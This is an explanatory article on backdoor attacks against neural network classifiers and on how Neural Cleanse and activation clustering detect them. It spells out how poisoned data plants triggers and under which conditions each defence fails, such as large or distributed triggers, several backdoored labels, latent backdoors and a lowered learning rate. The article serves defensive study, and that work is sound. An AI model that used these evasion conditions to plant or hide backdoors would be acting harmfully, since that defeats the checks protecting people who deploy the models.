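# How high-order backdoors test the assumptions of Neural Cleanse and activation clustering

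## Backdoored classifiers and the two ways of inspecting them

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a particular pattern or condition. On all other inputs the network works as its user expects. Anyone who controls the training data or the training process can insert a backdoor. Since 2017 researchers have steadily published new backdoors and defences against them, mostly for image classifiers. Two early and widely tested defences are activation clustering (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, 2018) and Neural Cleanse (Wang, Yao and colleagues, *Neural Cleanse*, 2019). They examine different things and make different assumptions about backdoors, so one may catch a backdoor that the other misses.

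### Classifiers, layers and activations

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories, whose names are called class labels. A network that classifies traffic signs might have the labels "stop", "speed limit" and "warning". It takes an image as a list of numbers that give the brightness and colour of each pixel. It then outputs one number per label, which can be read as a probability, and the label with the highest number is its answer.

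In between, the network computes in stages called layers. A layer consists of many small units, the neurons, and each neuron puts out a single number for a given input, its activation. To get that number the neuron takes a weighted sum of the activations in the layer before, adds a constant, and passes the result through a fixed non-linear function. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write this for layer $i$ as

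$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the list of that layer's activations, $w_i$ holds the weights, $b_i$ the constants, and $a_0$ is the input itself. Training consists of finding good values for the weights and constants. An algorithm adjusts them step by step until the network's answers on a large set of labelled examples come close to the labels.

The layers between input and output are the hidden layers, and the image affects the output only through the activations of the last one. Two images can get the same label from quite different activations. Suppose the score for "speed limit" is the sum of two activations, one that responds to printed digits and one that responds to a yellow sticker. A real speed-limit sign might give 5 and 0, and a stop sign with a sticker might give 0 and 5. The score is 5 both times, so the two images can be distinguished by their activations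 but not by their label.

### How a sticker becomes a trigger

Histories of the subject usually start with *BadNets*, whose best-known example is a stop sign with a sticker on it. Gu and colleagues used a sign detector and 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes. They copied training images of stop signs, pasted a small picture (the trigger) about the size of a Post-it note onto the lower part of each sign, and changed the copies' labels to "speed limit". A training example altered in this way is called a poisoned example. "Speed limit" is the target label, the class that the backdoored network gives to inputs with the trigger. The researchers did this separately with a yellow square, a bomb and a flower, producing three backdoored networks without changing the architecture.

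The training algorithm can be the ordinary one. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write what it minimises as two sums:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{\text{clean}} L\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) \;+\; \sum_{\text{poisoned}} L\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}),\, t\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights and constants, $f_\theta$ for the network, and $L$ for the loss, which measures how far an answer is from the label. The first sum runs over clean images $x$ with their correct labels $y$, and the second over images $\tilde{x}$ that carry the trigger and the target label $t$. A plain stop sign and its poisoned copy differ only in the sticker, so the network has to respond to the sticker to make both sums small across many such pairs.

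Gu and colleagues illustrate a backdoored classifier as two networks, one that classifies the sign and one that checks for the sticker, joined by a last layer that overrides the first network whenever the second detects the sticker. The attacker cannot deliver this design because the customer specifies the architecture, but training on poisoned data can fit both tasks into the weights of a single network. Gu and colleagues found something like the second network inside their traffic-sign networks, where three groups of neurons in a late layer were active only when the trigger was present.

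These neurons seem to produce part of the backdoor's effect as well as indicate that the trigger is present. The researchers retrained the final layers of a backdoored network to read Swedish signs, as a customer might after downloading it for a new purpose. The trigger still reduced accuracy, from 74.9% on clean signs to 61.6% on signs with the trigger. When the researchers multiplied the input weights of the three groups of neurons by 20 before retraining, accuracy with the trigger fell to 45.1%, while accuracy on clean signs fell less, to 68.3%.

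The amount of poisoned data an attacker needs varies widely. In Gu and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, poisoned images making up 10% of the training set were enough. Guo and colleagues describe a face-recognition attack from the same year that used black-framed glasses as the trigger and succeeded more than 90% of the time with about one poisoned example in 10,000.

### Why ordinary testing misses it

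An attacker wants a backdoored classifier to have both high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) defines clean accuracy as the share of test inputs without a trigger that the network labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that receive the target label.

In the stop-sign experiment both were. The yellow square turned 90.3% of stop signs into speed-limit signs, the bomb 94.2% and the flower 93.7%. Clean accuracy for the three networks was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a network that the researchers had trained honestly. They also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence. (They took the note off again afterwards.)

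The attack success rate depends on which inputs are counted. Gu and colleagues count stop signs, since their attack was aimed at them. Guo and colleagues count triggered inputs from every class except the target. If a test set has equal numbers of stop and warning signs, and a sticker works on 90% of the stop signs and none of the warning signs, the attack success rate is 90% by the first count and 45% by the second.

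A customer usually checks a new network on labelled images that were not used in training, and accepts it if its accuracy reaches an agreed level. None of these images carries the sticker, so the check measures clean accuracy, which the attacker has taken care to preserve, and not the attack success rate. Accuracy on one class of sign can sometimes hint at a backdoor. The network with the bomb trigger recognised only 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs, compared with 88.3% for the honest network. But a customer would need an honest network for comparison to notice the difference, and the yellow-square and flower networks came much closer to the honest one.

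Trying stickers at random is also impractical. In an image of 32 by 32 pixels, a four by four square of black or white pixels can have 65,536 patterns and sit in 841 positions, which makes about 55 million combinations for this one size, even without other colours.

Networks that nobody has tampered with also have weak spots. Gao and colleagues point to universal adversarial patches, which are patterns that someone can compute for an ordinary network and that make it misread many different inputs. They call such a patch a "ghost" backdoor because it has much the same effect as a real one, although nobody put it there. A pattern that fools a network is therefore poor evidence of tampering unless it stands out from the patterns that would fool an untampered network.

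### A finished model or a training set

A defender's options depend on what the defender has access to. A carmaker that buys a finished sign reader from a contractor, for example, has the network, including its weights, and some correctly labelled photographs of signs, but never sees the contractor's training images. This is the setting of Neural Cleanse. Wang and colleagues assume that the defender has the trained network, a set of correctly labelled samples and enough computing power to run tests. In their experiments they used the clean training set as the samples, but they found that test images worked about as well.

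The carmaker might instead train the network in-house, on images gathered from volunteers, contractors and the internet. Activation clustering is meant for this situation, in which the carmaker controls the training but does not trust the data. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker can alter some fraction of the training examples, including their labels, but cannot tamper with the training process or the final model. Unlike other backdoor defences at the time, their method needs no set of trusted examples.

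In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) consider a client who sends a dataset to a cloud provider and gets back a trained network. The client cannot be sure that the provider trained on that dataset and nothing else, so inspecting it for poison may be pointless. The client can still use Neural Cleanse, but a dishonest provider has more options than someone who can only slip images into a dataset. Jia and colleagues report that a provider can evade Neural Cleanse by lowering the learning rate, the size of the training steps, when it trains on the backdoored data.

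Most research has addressed the buyer's position. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that nearly 60% of the defences start from a trained model. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) makes the same distinction for text-generating models, between a defender who controls the training and one who receives a trained model.

Neural Cleanse looks for a label that the classifier will assign to inputs of all other classes after an unusually small change, the same one for every input. Activation clustering looks for a label whose training examples produce activations in the network that form two separate groups.

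In the running example, Neural Cleanse should find that a small patch near the bottom of the image is enough to make the network classify signs as speed limits, while making it classify them as warning signs takes a much larger change. Searching for an input change that makes the network give one chosen label is called trigger inversion. Activation clustering should find that the images labeled "speed limit" split into real speed-limit signs and stop signs with stickers. Neural Cleanse would then give the defender a suspect label and a rough copy of the trigger, and activation clustering would give a set of suspect images to remove or relabel.

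### What must be true of a backdoor for each to find it?

Jia and colleagues describe most earlier defences as signature-based, meaning that they rely on assumptions about what a backdoor should "look like". According to them, Neural Cleanse assumes that triggers are small, and activation clustering assumes that poisoned examples form their own cluster or stand out as outliers. Both assumptions fit a sticker trigger well. It is less clear that the algorithms need exactly these assumptions, or that the assumptions hold for other kinds of backdoor.

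The stop sign attack may not fit Wang and colleagues' definition of a backdoor, which must send arbitrary inputs to the target label, whatever their original class. Gu and colleagues relabelled only stop signs and reported the attack's success rates only for stop signs. Their sticker might also have made the network classify a warning sign as a speed limit, since nothing in the training data taught it otherwise. If not, the backdoor was source-specific, meaning that it works only on inputs from chosen classes, and a search for a change that moves every sign to "speed limit" could miss it. Wang and colleagues treated source-specific backdoors as a separate case, while Chen and colleagues included a source class in their definition.

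After more than 3,000 experiments, Abad and colleagues conclude that defences that cope with patch triggers struggle against more complex backdoors. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) rates activation-based filters as effective against many patch-style poisons with changed labels, but lists sample-specific triggers, whose pattern varies by input, as one of the remaining gaps. "Complex" can mean several things, three of which are easily confused.

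Trigger size is how much of the input the trigger changes. The usual measure gives every pixel a value between 0 (untouched) and 1 (fully replaced) and adds up the values. An opaque 4-by-4-pixel square has size 16. A tint that replaces a tenth of the colour in every pixel of a 32-by-32 image has size 102, although a person might barely notice it.

Trigger spread is how widely the changed parts are scattered across the input. If the square's sixteen pixels are distributed over the whole sign, the trigger's size is still 16, but its spread is far greater. *TABOR* (2019), a defence of the same kind as Neural Cleanse, penalises overly large triggers and scattered triggers separately, which would be redundant if size and spread always increased together.

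Order is the number of features that must act together to produce an effect that smaller groups of them do not. Suppose a yellow sticker at the bottom of the stop sign and a blue one at the top each leave the network's scores unchanged, but together make the network classify the sign as a speed limit. That backdoor has order two, regardless of the stickers' size or spacing. The tint can have order one even though it covers the entire image, if each tinted patch adds its own small share to the speed-limit score. A high-order backdoor depends on the joint state of several features, each with little or no effect alone. It can also use a single sticker. In what Gao and colleagues call a class-specific attack, the outcome depends on the trigger and the class of the input together. The sticker does nothing on a warning sign, and the network classifies a stop sign without the sticker correctly,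 but it classifies a stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit.

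## Neural Cleanse and its authors' own tests

Neural Cleanse compares how large a change it takes to push every input to each label. Wang and colleagues write $\delta_{\forall\to t}$ for the smallest change that makes a network give label $t$ to every input, and $|T_t|$ for the size of the attacker's trigger. They expect a backdoored network to satisfy

$$\delta_{\forall\to t} \;\le\; |T_t| \;\ll\; \min_{i \neq t}\, \delta_{\forall\to i}$$

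The left half is true almost by definition. If the trigger works on every input, it is one of the changes that work, so the smallest such change cannot be larger than the trigger. The right half is an assumption about attackers and networks. It holds if the trigger is much smaller than any change that would push every input to one of the other labels. Wang and colleagues expect this because an attacker who wants to avoid notice will keep the trigger small.

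### One search per label

The defender does not know the trigger, so the algorithm needs a general way to describe a change to an image. It uses two arrays of numbers. The pattern $p$ holds a colour for every pixel. The mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original. The altered image is

$$x' = (1 - m)\,x + m \cdot p$$

where the multiplication runs pixel by pixel. If a pixel has brightness 200 and the pattern has brightness 0 at that place, a mask value of 0.25 gives 150. The attacks known at the time used only 0 and 1, but fractional values allow the algorithm to adjust the mask in small steps and to calculate which steps help.

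For a given label $t$, the algorithm looks for the mask and pattern that solve

$$\min_{m,\,p} \; \sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(t,\, f(x')\big) \;+\; \lambda\,|m|$$

Here $X$ is the defender's set of clean images, $f$ is the network, and $\ell$ is the loss, which is low when the network gives the altered image the label $t$. The term $|m|$ is the trigger size, measured as the sum of the mask values. Unlike in training, the network's weights stay fixed and gradient descent adjusts the change to the input.

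The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily the search penalizes large changes. When it is low, the search finds changes that work but may be larger than necessary, while a high value keeps the changes small but may make them fail on many images. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that the change works on more than 99% of the clean images.

The algorithm then repeats the search with every other label as $t$. It recovers one trigger per label, whether or not the network has a backdoor, because a large enough change can make the network assign any label to any image. *Pick your Poison* (2023), a study of data poisoning, shows a recovered trigger for the class "airplane" that looks like an airplane. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), which proposes a defence for a model that matches images to text, reports that Neural Cleanse produced highly successful triggers for every class, backdoored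 or not. Only the size of a recovered trigger can therefore indicate a backdoor.

Searching label by label took Wang and colleagues 14.6 seconds per label on average for a face-recognition network with 1,283 labels, or 5.2 hours in total on one graphics card. For their largest networks, a full analysis could take 17 days. The ranking of the labels by trigger size settles after about ten steps of the search, so they stopped all the searches early and completed only those for the 100 labels with the smallest triggers and another 100 picked at random. This cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3.

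### The anomaly index

The last step is to decide whether one label's recovered trigger is unusually small. Call the recovered sizes $s_1, \dots, s_N$. The algorithm takes their median, then the distance of each size from that median, and then the median of those distances, known as the median absolute deviation. The anomaly index of label $i$ is

$$\frac{|s_i - \mathrm{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{median}_j\,|s_j - \mathrm{median}(s)|}$$

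The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its index is above 2 and its recovered trigger is smaller than the median. An unusually large trigger only means that the label is hard to reach.

Suppose a network has ten labels with recovered sizes 100, 95, 105, 110, 90, 98, 102, 97, 103 and 20. The median is 99. The distances from it are 1, 4, 6, 11, 9, 1, 3, 2, 4 and 79, and their median is 4, which the constant scales up to about 5.9. The last label's index is 79 divided by 5.9, or about 13, far above the threshold of 2, which no other label reaches.

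The mean and standard deviation would have worked less well here. In *Detecting outliers*, Leys, Ley and colleagues (2013) criticise the common rule of flagging values more than three standard deviations from the mean, because outliers distort both quantities. In the example, the 20 pulls the mean down to 92 and pushes the standard deviation up to about 26. The 20 is then only 2.8 standard deviations below the mean, so the rule misses it.

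Now suppose the last label's recovered size is 96 instead of 20. The median is still 99, the scaled deviation is about 5.2, and the label's index is about 0.6. Neural Cleanse flags nothing, even if the trigger works on every image. (The label with size 110 now has an index of 2.1, but the algorithm ignores it because its size is above the median.) With the other nine sizes unchanged, the algorithm would flag the last label only if its size were 87 or less. Neural Cleanse can therefore miss a backdoor whose label is easier to reach than most, but not much easier.

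### Six backdoored networks

Wang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on six backdoored networks. They trained four themselves with the *BadNets* method, poisoning at least a tenth of the training images with a white square in the bottom right corner. The other two, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, came from the inventors of the Trojan Attack, in which the attacker designs a trigger to produce the strongest possible response in particular neurons, then retrains the network to connect those neurons to the target label.

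| Network | Task | Labels | Trigger size | Recovered size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 10 | 16 | 12.0 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 14.7 |
| YouTube Face | Faces | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 |
| PubFig | Faces | 65 | 576 | 171.1 |
| Trojan Square | Faces | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Trojan Watermark | Faces | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 |

The attack success rates were between 97.0% and 99.9%. All six backdoored networks had an anomaly index above 3 for the label with the smallest recovered trigger, while the index stayed below 2 in clean versions of the same networks. Neural Cleanse also identified the right target label every time.

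Neural Cleanse also flagged some uninfected labels, one in Trojan Square and 23 in YouTube Face. A threshold of 2 makes this likely when there are many labels. If trigger sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of uninfected labels would fall below the cut-off by chance, or roughly 29 out of 1,283. But the clean YouTube Face network had no flagged labels, so the normal distribution is only a rough guide. Wang and colleagues consider these false alarms harmless because repairing the uninfected labels too lowered accuracy by less than 1%.

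In the four *BadNets* networks, the recovered triggers appeared in the same corner as the real ones and looked much like them, though some pixels were missing and some were the wrong colour. In the two Trojan networks, the recovered triggers differed from the attacker's in position and appearance and were about eleven and six times smaller, but they still worked. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Trojan Attack disturbs many neurons besides the intended ones, so that a wide range of patterns can set off the backdoor, and the search finds the smallest of these.

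This matters for the claim that Neural Cleanse assumes small triggers. The Trojan triggers covered 7% of the image, several times the share of the white squares, but the algorithm measures the smallest change that works. A large trigger can therefore escape detection only if no much smaller change has the same effect.

### Larger triggers, more labels and chosen sources

Wang and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method with more complicated triggers. They replaced the white square with a square of random colours in four networks, and tried triangles and checkerboards on the traffic signs. Neural Cleanse detected all of these backdoors.

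Large enough triggers evaded Neural Cleanse. On traffic sign images of 32 by 32 pixels, the researchers gradually enlarged the white square from 4 by 4 to 16 by 16 pixels, and the recovered trigger grew with it. Once the square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the image, the recovered trigger was similar in size to those for the other labels, and the anomaly index fell below 2. The largest detectable trigger covered 18% of the image for handwritten digits and 39% for YouTube Face.

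These limits depend on the network as well as the method. A trigger is easier to detect when the labels without a backdoor require a larger change, and Wang and colleagues found that this change tends to grow with the number of labels. A square that stands out in a network with a thousand labels can therefore blend in when there are only ten. Yao, one of the method's inventors, names large triggers as its first limitation in his later thesis, *Practical Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning Systems* (2020). He adds that the threshold of 2 might need recalibrating for a different system.

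An attacker can also backdoor many labels at once, each with its own trigger, so that small triggers are no longer unusual. Suppose five labels in the ten-label example have a recovered size of 20 and the other five have 100, 95, 105, 110 and 90. The median drops to 55 and the scaled deviation rises to about 52, so each backdoored label has an index of only 0.7. In Wang and colleagues' tests, detection became very difficult with more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign labels backdoored. Detection worked for up to 3 of 10 digits, 24 of 65 faces in PubFig and 375 of 1,283 in YouTube Face.

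Only the comparison between labels fails in this case. The search still recovered the right trigger for every backdoored label in the traffic-sign network, and these triggers were all smaller than those of the clean labels. A cautious defender could inspect the recovered triggers by eye or repair every label. When the researchers repaired every label in a traffic-sign network with all 43 labels backdoored, the average attack success rate dropped to 2.83%.

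A single run of Neural Cleanse can miss triggers when several target the same label. The researchers trained a traffic-sign network to respond to a white square in any of nine positions. One run found and removed only one of the nine triggers, but after three rounds of detection and repair, all nine had success rates below 5%.

The last variant was a source-specific backdoor, which the ordinary search is not designed to find. Wang and colleagues changed the search to look for a change that pushes images from one source class to one target label, then compared the sizes of the recovered changes across all source-target pairs. They report only one test of this method, in which it found a backdoor for one pair of digits.

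But the number of searches grows quickly with the number of labels. Ten labels make 90 pairs, while 1,283 labels make about 1.6 million, and searching them all at 14.6 seconds each would take about nine months. Wang and colleagues mention a way to split up the problem that would need far fewer searches, but leave its evaluation to future work. The modified search also helps only if the extra condition is the class of the input. If the sticker works only when a second object is in the picture, sorting the images by class does not isolate the ones that contain that object.

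### Filtering, pruning and unlearning

Wang and colleagues propose three ways to counter a backdoor once Neural Cleanse has found its trigger. One filters inputs, and the other two change the network itself. Two of these three methods depend on individual neurons.

To find the neurons involved, Neural Cleanse compares activations in the second-to-last layer on clean images and on the same images with the recovered trigger, then ranks the neurons by the difference. The attack still worked when all but the top 1% of neurons in the layer were set to zero. In the traffic-sign network, that 1% is about five of the layer's 512 neurons. These are compromised neurons, meaning they respond strongly to the trigger and carry much of the backdoor's effect. Their average activation was 43 on clean images, 270 with the recovered trigger and 304 with the original.

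The input filter measures the average activation of the top 1% of neurons for each incoming image and rejects the image if that average is too high. At a threshold that wrongly rejected 5% of clean images, the filter missed fewer than 1.63% of the triggered images in the four *BadNets* networks. In the two Trojan networks it missed 4.3% and 28.5%.

Pruning permanently sets neurons' outputs to zero, starting with the highest-ranked, until the recovered trigger stops working. Removing the top 1% was far from enough. In the traffic-sign network, the researchers had to prune about 30% of the layer to bring the attack success rate close to zero, and accuracy on clean images fell by 5 percentage points. They attribute the need for so much pruning to redundancy, since lower-ranked neurons can also carry the backdoor when the top ones are gone. A small group of neurons can therefore be sufficient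 for a backdoor without being necessary for it.

Pruning worked poorly in two situations. One was YouTube Face, where the layer has only 160 neurons and many of them are used for both the backdoor and ordinary recognition. Pruning enough neurons to lower the attack success rate to 1.6% also lowered accuracy from 97.55% to 81.4%. Pruning the last convolutional layer, an earlier layer that still processes the image by region, solved this. In all four *BadNets* networks, removing at most 8% of that layer's neurons brought the attack success rate below 1% and reduced accuracy by less than 0.8%. However, the defender has to find the right layer by trial.

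In Trojan Square, the recovered trigger was a poor test of whether pruning had removed the backdoor. After the researchers pruned 30% of the neurons, the recovered trigger worked on only 10.1% of images, but the attacker's original trigger still worked on 87.3%. A defender would have thought the repair largely successful, because they have only the recovered trigger to test with.

Unlearning retrains the network on images that carry the recovered trigger but have their correct labels. The researchers took a tenth of the clean training data (all of it for PubFig, which is small), added the recovered trigger to a fifth of these images and trained for one pass over the data. As a control, they retrained on clean images alone.

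| Network | Attack success before | After unlearning | After clean retraining | Accuracy before and after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9% | 0.6% | 93.4% | 98.5%, 97.7% |
| GTSRB | 97.4% | 0.1% | 95.7% | 96.5%, 92.9% |
| YouTube Face | 97.2% | 6.7% | 95.1% | 97.5%, 97.9% |
| PubFig | 97.0% | 6.1% | 93.3% | 95.7%, 97.4% |
| Trojan Square | 99.9% | 3.7% | 10.9% | 70.8%, 79.2% |
| Trojan Watermark | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 71.4%, 78.8% |

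Unlearning was the best of the three repairs. In the control, retraining on clean data alone left the backdoors in the *BadNets* networks almost intact, so the recovered trigger was essential for removing them. The same retraining largely removed the Trojan backdoors. Wang and colleagues suggest that these depend on a few specially adjusted neurons, which ordinary training soon resets.

The table gives the success rate of the attacker's original trigger. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that this is the wrong thing to measure. They applied three repair methods, including unlearning by fine-tuning, to backdoored image classifiers. Even where the original trigger then worked no more often than chance, they could compute other changes to the images that produced the target label more than 90% of the time. But they compute these changes separately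 for each image, and such changes also exist for untampered networks, so the 90% alone does not prove that the backdoor survived. Better evidence is that the changes can shift the network's activations in the same direction as the original trigger did, even when they were computed only to produce the target label.

### What the detection test needs

Neural Cleanse can find a backdoor only if a single change works on nearly every input. Its search sums the loss over all the clean images and requires the trigger to work on 99% of them. If a sticker makes the model misread only stop signs as speed limits, the recovered trigger must also convert all the other signs, so its size approaches that of a trigger recovered for a label with no backdoor. Sample-specific triggers also break this assumption, unless some fixed pattern activates the same backdoor.

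The change must also be unusually small compared with the changes other labels require. Guo and colleagues state the assumption more narrowly, as a "small local trigger" that overwrites an area such as a square or a sticker. But the formula doesn't require the trigger to be local, because the penalty $|m|$ depends on the trigger's size and not its spread. A scattered trigger might still be harder for the search to find.

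The backdoor must also respond to something that a mask and a fixed pattern can express. A uniform tint fits the formula, with a mask value of 0.1 everywhere, so if it escapes detection, the reason is its size. A trigger that bends the image or changes its style does not fit, because the new value of each pixel depends on the rest of the picture. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, by a different research group (Wang, Mei and colleagues), reports that existing inversion methods fail on triggers such as style changes because they look for a static pattern in the input.

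Even when a small change exists, gradient descent has to find it. The size it finds is only an upper limit on the smallest change that works, so a poor search makes the backdoored label look more ordinary than it is. According to *Pick your Poison*, the search can get stuck in a local minimum, a solution that no small step improves, and miss even the patch triggers that Neural Cleanse was designed for. A trigger whose parts have no effect until all are present might be especially hard to find, because the search gets no signal from individual parts.

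Yao found that the search also fails on what he calls a latent backdoor. The attacker ties the trigger to the activations of an intermediate layer, in a network that others will later adapt to their own labels. When Yao ran Neural Cleanse on an adapted network, it produced a trigger very different from the real one. He attributes this to the search running from the input to the final label, which he says leaves it unable to detect a manipulation that ends at an intermediate layer. Such a mismatch does not always prevent detection, as the two Trojan networks show.

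Finally, most labels must be free of backdoors, because the method compares each label with the rest. With only two labels, this comparison cannot single out either one. The median lies halfway between the two trigger sizes, so both are equally far from it and the index of each is always 1 divided by 1.4826, or 0.67, however small one of them is. *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (2022) avoids the problem by examining each class on its own, with a statistic whose threshold does not depend on the other classes.

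None of these premises concerns where the backdoor sits in the network. The search uses only the network's output and its gradient with respect to the input, and the anomaly index uses only the recovered sizes. The filter and pruning do depend on the backdoor being localised in particular neurons, and they also need the recovered trigger to activate the same neurons as the original. Wang and colleagues checked this by comparing the top 1% of neurons for each trigger and dividing the number that the two groups shared by the number in either group. This ratio was between 0.58 and 0.89 for the *BadNets* networks but only 0.10 and 0.12 for the Trojan networks. Pruning failed in Trojan Square, but the detection test flagged the right label in both Trojan networks.

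The researchers had first tried to detect backdoors through neurons. Yao recounts that they expected compromised neurons to be inactive on clean images, so they removed the least active neurons from a traffic-sign network. Removing 78.1% of the second-to-last layer lowered accuracy to 60.4%, but the attack still succeeded more than 82.3% of the time. They then computed which weights in the last layer would change most if training continued on clean images alone, and checked whether most of these weights led to a single label. This worked for handwritten digits but failed for traffic signs, where the backdoor mostly lowered the other labels' scores instead of raising the target's.

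## Activation clustering and its authors' own tests

Chen and colleagues also look for backdoors inside the network, but they compare training examples instead of ranking neurons or weights. They assume that a backdoored network gives clean and poisoned examples the same label for different reasons. It labels a real speed-limit sign "speed limit" because it detects speed-limit features, but it gives a stop sign that has a sticker on it the same label because it detects stop-sign features together with the sticker.

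### From a training set to pairs of clusters

The defender first trains a network on the suspect data, including any poisoned examples. They then run every training example through the network, record the activations of the last hidden layer, and group these activations by label. The algorithm then processes each label separately.

Chen and colleagues chose the last hidden layer because earlier layers respond to low-level features, which they expected to add mostly noise. On handwritten digits, detection improved when they used this layer alone.

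A layer can have thousands of neurons, and distances between points become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. The algorithm therefore uses independent component analysis to reduce each list of activations to ten numbers. Each number is a weighted sum of the original activations, with weights chosen to make the ten sums as statistically independent as possible. Reducing to six or fourteen numbers worked about as well. Principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums that vary most, worked less well.

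The next step is k-means clustering with two clusters. It places two centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. The aim is to make

$$\sum_{k=1}^{2}\;\sum_{a \in C_k} \lVert a - \mu_k \rVert^2$$

as small as possible, where $a$ is the reduced list of activations for one example, $C_k$ is a cluster and $\mu_k$ its centre. Chen and colleagues tried three other clustering methods and found k-means the best for speed and accuracy. But k-means always returns two clusters, even for a label with no poison at all, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned.

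### Three ways to judge the clusters

The rule that needs the least computation compares cluster sizes. Chen and colleagues found that a clean class tends to split roughly in half, while a class with 15% poison splits into 15% and 85%. A defender who believes an attacker could have poisoned at most a third of any class can treat any cluster below that share as suspect.

The second rule uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. For each example, let $u$ be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and $v$ its average distance to the members of the other cluster. Its score is $(v-u)/\max(u,v)$, and the silhouette score is the average over all examples. It is close to 1 for two tight, distant clusters and close to 0 for overlapping ones. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 and treat the smaller cluster as the poisoned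 one.

The third rule, exclusionary reclassification, takes the most computation. The defender trains a new network without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify the examples in that cluster. The new network should classify most clean speed-limit signs as speed limits. It should classify stop signs with stickers as stop signs, because it has never learned to associate the sticker with speed limits. If $l$ examples get the label they had in the dataset and $p$ get the most common other label, the score is $l/p$, and a score below 1 indicates poison.

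Chen and colleagues compared the rules on ten classes, each in a poisoned and a clean version. Retraining clearly separated the two versions, with scores of at most 0.13 for the poisoned classes and at least 3.5 for the clean ones. The rules based on cluster size and silhouette score were less reliable. A class of warning signs with 30% poison split into clusters of 29% and 71%, but two clean digit classes split into 30% and 70%, so no size threshold could reliably separate them. A silhouette threshold of 0.12 would have caught eight of the ten poisoned classes without flagging a clean one. The warning signs had a silhouette score of 0.09 both with and without poison, although Chen and colleagues write that poisoning consistently raised a class's score.

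A person can also look at the clusters. For images, Chen and colleagues average the members of each cluster or arrange them in a mosaic. In the traffic-sign case, this showed stop signs with notes on them. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents IBM's software library that includes the method, describes a mosaic for the digit five in which one cluster consists of fours with a small dot in the corner.

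To repair the network, the defender can delete the poisoned examples and retrain from scratch, or restore their original labels and continue training. The second option is faster. On a digit network with 33% poison, it took 14 passes over the relabelled examples, while retraining from scratch took 80 passes over the full dataset. The error on a mix of clean and triggered images fell from 31–35%, depending on the digit, to at most 1.6%.

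### Digits, traffic signs and film reviews

For the digits, Chen and colleagues inverted a few pixels in the bottom right corner and relabelled each digit as the next one up, so that a 3 with the trigger became a 4 and a 9 became a 0. With 10% poison in each class, the clusters separated clean from poisoned examples with 99.97% accuracy. Because a method that flags nothing would still be 90% accurate, they also report an F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the poison and flags few clean examples. The F1 score was 99.96%. Results with 15% and 33% poison were nearly identical.

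The same procedure did much worse on raw pixels than on the network's activations. At 10% poison, its accuracy was 58.6% and its F1 score was 15.8%. At 33% poison, they were 90.8% and 86.4%. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) similarly reports that a different statistical test for poison worked on the network's activations but not on the original data. Training on the poisoned data seems to make the poison easier to find.

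The traffic-sign experiment repeated the stop-sign attack from *BadNets* with five classes of sign. Activation clustering found all the poison, with no false alarms, at poison rates of 15% and 33%. At 10% or less, the researchers could not get the backdoor to work. For text, they added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews and labelled them negative. Poison made up 10% of the negative class, and the clustering again separated it perfectly. One cluster had 4,798 reviews and the other 479. The main topics of the smaller cluster included the signature along with "good" and "fun", which are unexpected in negative reviews.

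Real classes often contain several kinds of thing, and k-means might separate those kinds instead of separating clean examples from poisoned ones. To test this, Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into a single class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. The clusters still separated clean from poisoned examples with 99.9% accuracy. Accuracy was 100% for the class of warning signs, which range from pedestrian crossings to road dips, when it was poisoned with both stop signs and speed limit signs.

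Their explanation is that a network learns only the distinctions it needs. If 7s and 8s have the same label, the network doesn't need to distinguish them, so their activations stay close together. But it must still separate clean 4s from clean 7s, and a poisoned 4 still looks mostly like a 4. In a plot of the activations, the poisoned examples lay near clean examples of their original classes and well away from the merged class.

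But training doesn't force poisoned and clean activations to differ. The training loss measures only how well the network predicts the given label, so a network that gave a poisoned 4 exactly the activations of a 7 would do just as well. Chen and colleagues considered an attacker who designs poison to resemble the target class in its activations. They saw no obvious way to do this within their threat model, where the attacker controls neither the architecture nor the training settings, but they add that the question needs more work.

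### The premises

The first premise is that clean and poisoned examples with the same label differ in the last hidden layer. A difference in an earlier layer doesn't help detection if it has disappeared by the last one.

The difference must also remain after the activations are reduced to ten numbers. Neither reduction method uses information about which examples are poisoned, so either can discard the combination of activations that would distinguish them from clean examples.

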